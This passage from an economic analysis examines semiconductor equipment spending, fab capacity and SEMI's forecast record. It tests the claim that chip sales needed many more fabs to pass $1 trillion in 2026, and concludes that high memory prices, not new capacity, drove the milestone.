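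These forecasts suggest that a slump in 2027 is less likely, but they offer little information about what happens after the shortage ends. A long contract guarantees high revenue only if it also fixes the price and the customer can keep paying. Gartner said in April that memory inflation was not "perennial" and that meaningful relief would not come before late 2027. It also advised buyers to be cautious about contracts that extend beyond 2027 at unfavorable prices, which makes sense only if memory is likely to become cheaper. The first real test of Manocha's view that long expansion is replacing boom and bust will come when the new memory fabs are in full production.

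## Equipment spending and factory capacity

Manocha argued that chip sales could not reach $1 trillion without many more fabs than companies had planned. Sales passed $1 trillion in August 2026, before those extra fabs were built. The industry is processing about 11 percent more silicon than in 2025 and earning almost twice as much from each square inch.

### How SEMI makes its forecasts

SEMI collects data from both the companies that sell chip-making machines and the companies that buy them.

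Members of SEMI and of the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan report every month how much they have billed customers. SEMI combines the figures, which cover seven regions and more than 22 types of equipment, and generally delivers them about six weeks after the month ends, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). These billings are measured results, like the WSTS figures for chip sales.

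SEMI tracks equipment buyers through a database of individual fabs. It says its analysts interview executives, visit sites and read financial statements. According to SEMI's *Fab Reports* (2022), they follow each fab from the first plan through ground breaking, construction, machine installation, "first silicon" (the first wafers) and volume production. The third-quarter edition of SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 fabs and production lines, including 150 future ones, some of which are more likely than others to reach volume production.

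SEMI updates its fab forecasts every quarter and its equipment sales forecasts twice a year, in July and December. It bases the sales forecasts on the billings, the fab database and information from the largest equipment suppliers.

The forecast of equipment sales includes machines for testing and packaging finished chips, while the fab database covers only spending on machines for fabs. Even so, the database's 2026 figure for fab equipment, $159 billion, is higher than the $143.9 billion in the July sales forecast. The database figure is newer, and SEMI had just raised it, which probably explains part of the gap.

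### From an order to a finished chip

A chipmaker that needs more output usually has to build a new factory, or fab, first. SemiWiki reports that C.C. Wei, chief executive of the contract chipmaker TSMC, says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. The machines go in once the clean room, the dust-free hall that houses them, is ready. An order counts as a billing only when the equipment maker invoices it, and the chips come later.

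Chipmakers can add output sooner by converting existing machines than by building new fabs. TSMC is converting machines in Taiwan from its 5-nanometer process to the newer 3-nanometer one, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Its new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan will start volume production in the first half of 2027, and its second fab in Japan will follow in 2028.

In January 2026 the equipment maker Lam Research said a shortage of clean rooms was holding back spending, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. In a later call, the company expected shortages of clean-room space and certain components to keep limiting chipmakers and equipment companies in 2027. These shortages keep equipment sales from rising as fast as chip prices, even when chipmakers have the money to buy more.

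### Equipment forecasts compared with results

SEMI has raised its forecast for 2025 or 2026 in every release since December 2024, apart from a small cut to the 2026 figure in July 2025.

| Published | 2025, $ billion | 2026, $ billion | 2027, $ billion | 2028, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 121 | 139 | – | – |
| July 2025 | 125.5 | 138.1 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 133 | 145 | 156 | – |
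| July 2026 | about 134.7 (implied) | 165.9 | – | 229.5 |
| Measured billings | 135.1 | 125.9 in nine months | – | – |

SEMI (2026) reported in April that equipment billings totaled $135.1 billion in 2025. SEMI's first forecast for that year was about 10 percent too low (SEMI, 2024). Its July 2025 forecast was 7 percent too low, and its December forecast was less than 2 percent too low (SEMI, 2025). The forecast from July 2026 implies almost the same total for 2025 as the billings report, so it is reasonable to check SEMI's forecasts against its billings.

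SEMI's forecast of total equipment sales for 2025 was more accurate than its forecasts for NAND and DRAM equipment. In December 2025, it expected that year's sales to reach $14.0 billion for NAND equipment and $22.5 billion for DRAM equipment. The growth rates in its July 2026 release imply that sales were about $10.6 billion for NAND and $27.9 billion for DRAM. Unless SEMI moved some sales from one category to the other, chipmakers spent far less on NAND equipment than it had expected, shortly before NAND became scarce.

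SEMI's regional forecasts were also wrong. In July 2025 it expected spending to increase significantly everywhere except China and Europe. Spending in North America then fell by 20 percent, to $10.9 billion, while Taiwan's rose by 90 percent, to $31.5 billion.

In December 2025, SEMI forecast equipment spending of $145 billion for 2026. In July, SEMI (2026) raised that forecast to $165.9 billion, more than it had previously forecast for 2027. Equipment for making DRAM accounted for about $13 billion of the increase.

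Even the July figure now looks too low. Billings were $36.55 billion in the first quarter, according to SEMI (2026), and $40.53 billion in the second, according to a September release from SEMI (2026). They reached $48.84 billion in the third, 45 percent more than a year earlier. For the July forecast to be right, fourth-quarter billings would have to be

165.9 − (36.55 + 40.53 + 48.84) ≈ $40.0 billion.

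That would be 18 percent below the third quarter, after three record quarters in a row. If billings stayed at the third-quarter level, the year would end at about $175 billion, 29 percent above 2025. SEMI published its last two year-end forecasts in early or mid-December, so it will probably raise the 2026 figure again within weeks.

On this record, SEMI's forecasts of equipment spending have been too low, even though its members benefit when chipmakers build. The errors were much smaller than those in forecasts of chip sales. If equipment spending for 2026 ends at $175 billion, SEMI's forecast from December 2025 will have been 17 percent too low, whereas the WSTS forecast of chip sales from the same month will have been about 46 percent too low. This is partly because machines need space and take time to install, while chip prices can double within months.

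The 2028 figure is harder to judge. SEMI expects sales of wafer fab equipment, which excludes testing and packaging machines, to reach $200 billion that year. Lam Research expects them to exceed $200 billion in 2027, although the two may define the category slightly differently.

### Manocha's count of missing fabs

In Vienna in March 2024, Manocha argued that planned capacity was too small and said 109 fabs were due to open by 2026, Dahad reported. By November he counted 108 new fabs through 2027, with 78 in Asia, 18 in the Americas and 12 in Europe and the Middle East. According to the slides by Manocha and colleagues, the industry still needed more than 50 additional fabs by 2030 "for the AI Wave".

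The shortfall had shrunk by May 2025, when Manocha (2025) listed 105 new fabs through 2028, 84 of them in progress, in his webinar slides, *Semiconductor CAPEX and Capacity Outlook*. He put the additional need at just over 30. The total was therefore at least 135, compared with at least 158 six months earlier. LaRont reported that in October 2025 Manocha spoke of more than 150 new fabs by 2030, but this time described them as on the way.

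The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. But his sales forecast for 2030 stayed at $1 trillion, and neither set of slides shows how he derived the number of fabs from it.

The number of fabs is also a poor measure of output. SEMI's count of 97 fabs due to open from 2023 to 2025 covered plants using wafers from 50 mm to 300 mm across, according to I-Connect007's *Eighteen New Semiconductor Fabs to Start Construction in 2025*. A 300 mm wafer has 36 times the area of a 50 mm one. Fifty more fabs could therefore add a lot of capacity or very little, and fabs for car chips would not have eased the memory shortage.

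### Capacity and the outlook for new fabs

Wafers per month are a better measure of capacity. SEMI (2024) put worldwide capacity at 29.6 million wafers a month in 2023 and expected it to grow by 6.4 percent in 2024. SEMI later forecast 33.6 million for 2025. Its latest published growth rates, 5 percent for 2026 and 6 percent for 2027, would bring the total to about 35 million and then 37 million. These totals are probably in 200 mm wafer equivalents, SEMI's usual unit, so they are not directly comparable with the 300 mm wafer counts below.

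From 2023 to 2026, then, capacity grew by roughly 19 percent while annual chip sales more than tripled.

Wafer capacity for memory is growing especially slowly. In June, SEMI (2026) forecast that memory makers would spend $52 billion on equipment for 300 mm fabs in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, but it expected their capacity to rise only from 4.1 million to 4.2 million wafers a month. Much of the money goes into upgrades that fit more storage onto each wafer, such as NAND with more layers. Output measured in bits will therefore grow faster than the number of wafers, though the switch to high-bandwidth memory partly offsets this gain.

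Older fabs that use 200 mm wafers are hardly part of the boom. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) puts their capacity at 7.9 million wafers a month in 2026, up 3 percent, and forecasts three years of falling equipment spending after that.

SEMI's forecast of spending on 300 mm fab equipment has risen as quickly as its forecast of equipment sales. In October 2025 it expected spending of $116 billion in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach $374B by 2028* (2025). By April 2026 it had raised this to $133 billion and expected $172 billion in 2029 (SEMI, 2026). Its October 2026 forecasts are $149 billion for 2026 and $227 billion for 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026).

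In its longer forecast, SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects that spending will fall by 6 percent in 2030, the industry's target date in Manocha's speeches, and grow again in 2031.

SEMI also expects chipmakers to start building 20 new 300 mm fabs or production lines in 2026 and 18 in 2027, excluding those used only for research. Construction spending, which is separate from equipment spending, should grow from $47.5 billion in 2026 to $63.3 billion in 2027. Thirteen fabs or lines are due to open or produce their first wafers in 2026, and 23 in 2027. 박 (2026) points out in *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러* that output still takes time to rise after that.

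American fabs are expected to receive a growing share of the machines. Clark Tseng, SEMI's head of market intelligence, said US spending on 300 mm equipment would rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029 (이, 2026, *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*). Evertiq and 박 give the same amounts for the Americas as a whole, which is probably correct because SEMI reports its forecasts by region. The increase is about 31 percent a year, twice the world rate, and would raise the region's share of spending from 12 to 18 percent. This is one of SEMI's less secure forecasts, given its miss in North America in 2025.

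### Testing the claim that $1 trillion needed more fabs

In his Munich speech in November 2023, Manocha asked for at least 50 more fabs. By Wei's timetable, a fab started that day would have opened between late 2025 and late 2026 and reached full output between late 2026 and late 2028. Fabs built in response to the speech could therefore have contributed almost nothing to the industry's first trillion-dollar year.

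Equipment sales make the same point in money. Dividing them by chip sales gives the following shares.

| Period | Equipment sales, $ billion | Chip sales, $ billion | Equipment as a share of chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 117.1 | 630.5 | 18.6% |
| 2025 | 135.1 | 795.6 | 17.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 77.1 | 702 | 11.0% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 48.8 | 517.7 | 9.4% |
| 2026 (forecast and estimate) | 165.9 | 1,803 | 9.2% |

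If the full-year figures hold, equipment sales will grow by 23 percent in a year when chip sales grow by 127 percent. To keep pace, equipment makers would have to sell about $306 billion of machines. The ratio of equipment sales to chip sales also fell in the third quarter, for which the figures are measured rather than forecast. In the same quarter a year earlier, equipment billings were $33.66 billion (SEMI, 2025), or 16 percent of chip sales.

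The ratio is imperfect evidence about prices because machines sold in 2026 will mostly make chips in later years, so a low ratio could simply mean that investment is late. Shipments of blank silicon wafers are a more direct measure of how much the industry is producing.

SEMI (2026) reported that wafer makers shipped 3,275 million square inches in the first quarter, and its July release (SEMI (2026)) gave 3,573 million for the second. Third-quarter shipments were 3,756 million, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). The nine-month total is about 11 percent higher than in 2025. Chip sales over the same months rose by about 119 percent, from $557 billion to $1,220 billion. Sales per square inch of silicon were therefore

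1,220 ÷ 10.60 ≈ $115, compared with 557 ÷ 9.54 ≈ $58 a year earlier.

Higher prices for the same chips explain only part of that increase. Companies are also making more AI processors, which sell for far more per square inch than a chip for a washing machine, and some of the wafers shipped in the summer have not yet become chips. But the extra silicon alone would have raised sales by only about 11 percent. The rest came from higher prices and a more expensive mix of chips, and memory prices contributed the most.

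Manocha's argument holds only if revenue per wafer stays roughly constant. In 2024, the industry had capacity for about 31.5 million wafers a month and sales of $630.5 billion. At that rate, $1 trillion in sales would have required capacity for about 50 million wafers a month, but the industry passed $1 trillion with about 35 million.

Manocha's argument was therefore wrong about revenue but closer to the truth about supply, because there were too few fabs to meet demand in 2026, at least for memory. That shortage raised prices and brought the trillion-dollar mark forward. With 50 more fabs, several of them making DRAM and NAND, buyers would have had more chips and the industry might well have reported lower sales.

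Current building plans weaken even the milder claim that the industry needed extra fabs to reach $1 trillion by 2030 at normal prices. SEMI expects 300 mm capacity to grow by 7 percent in 2026 and about 8 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, which would leave it 35 percent larger than in 2025. If total sales grew in line with that capacity and revenue per wafer stayed at its 2025 level, sales would reach about $1.07 trillion in 2029. This rough calculation includes projects that companies added after Manocha first complained of a shortfall, some of which may be the fabs he was asking for.

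### Future shortages of fabs, workers and power

High prices have postponed the need for more output, but that need will return if prices fall. At the 2025 rate of $58 per square inch, the silicon shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would have brought in about $620 billion in chip sales, around half the actual amount. To keep sales near $1.8 trillion at that rate, the industry would need roughly twice as much silicon, far more than SEMI expects it to be able to process by 2029. If prices do fall that far, a drop in sales is more likely than the construction of that much capacity.

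Shortages of particular chips can persist even if the industry has enough capacity overall. TechSoda expects TSMC's supply to remain tight for about three years despite its new fabs. The 23 fabs and lines due to start up in 2027 should help, but fabs whose construction begins that year will open around 2029 or 2030.

Sales and equipment figures are poor evidence of whether the industry will have enough people to run the new fabs. At SEMICON West in 2025, Sesha Varadarajan of Lam Research said that the industry was short of two million skilled workers and that the gap would reach three million by 2030, LaRont reported. The rise in sales since then does not show that the gap has narrowed, since a fab can earn more from higher prices without hiring anyone.

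Varadarajan thought power might be the biggest barrier and called for chips that use less of it. Power shortages could push chip prices up or down, depending on where they occur. Too little power at fabs would reduce chip production and worsen the chip shortage, while too little at data centers would reduce demand and could end the chip shortage before the new fabs open.
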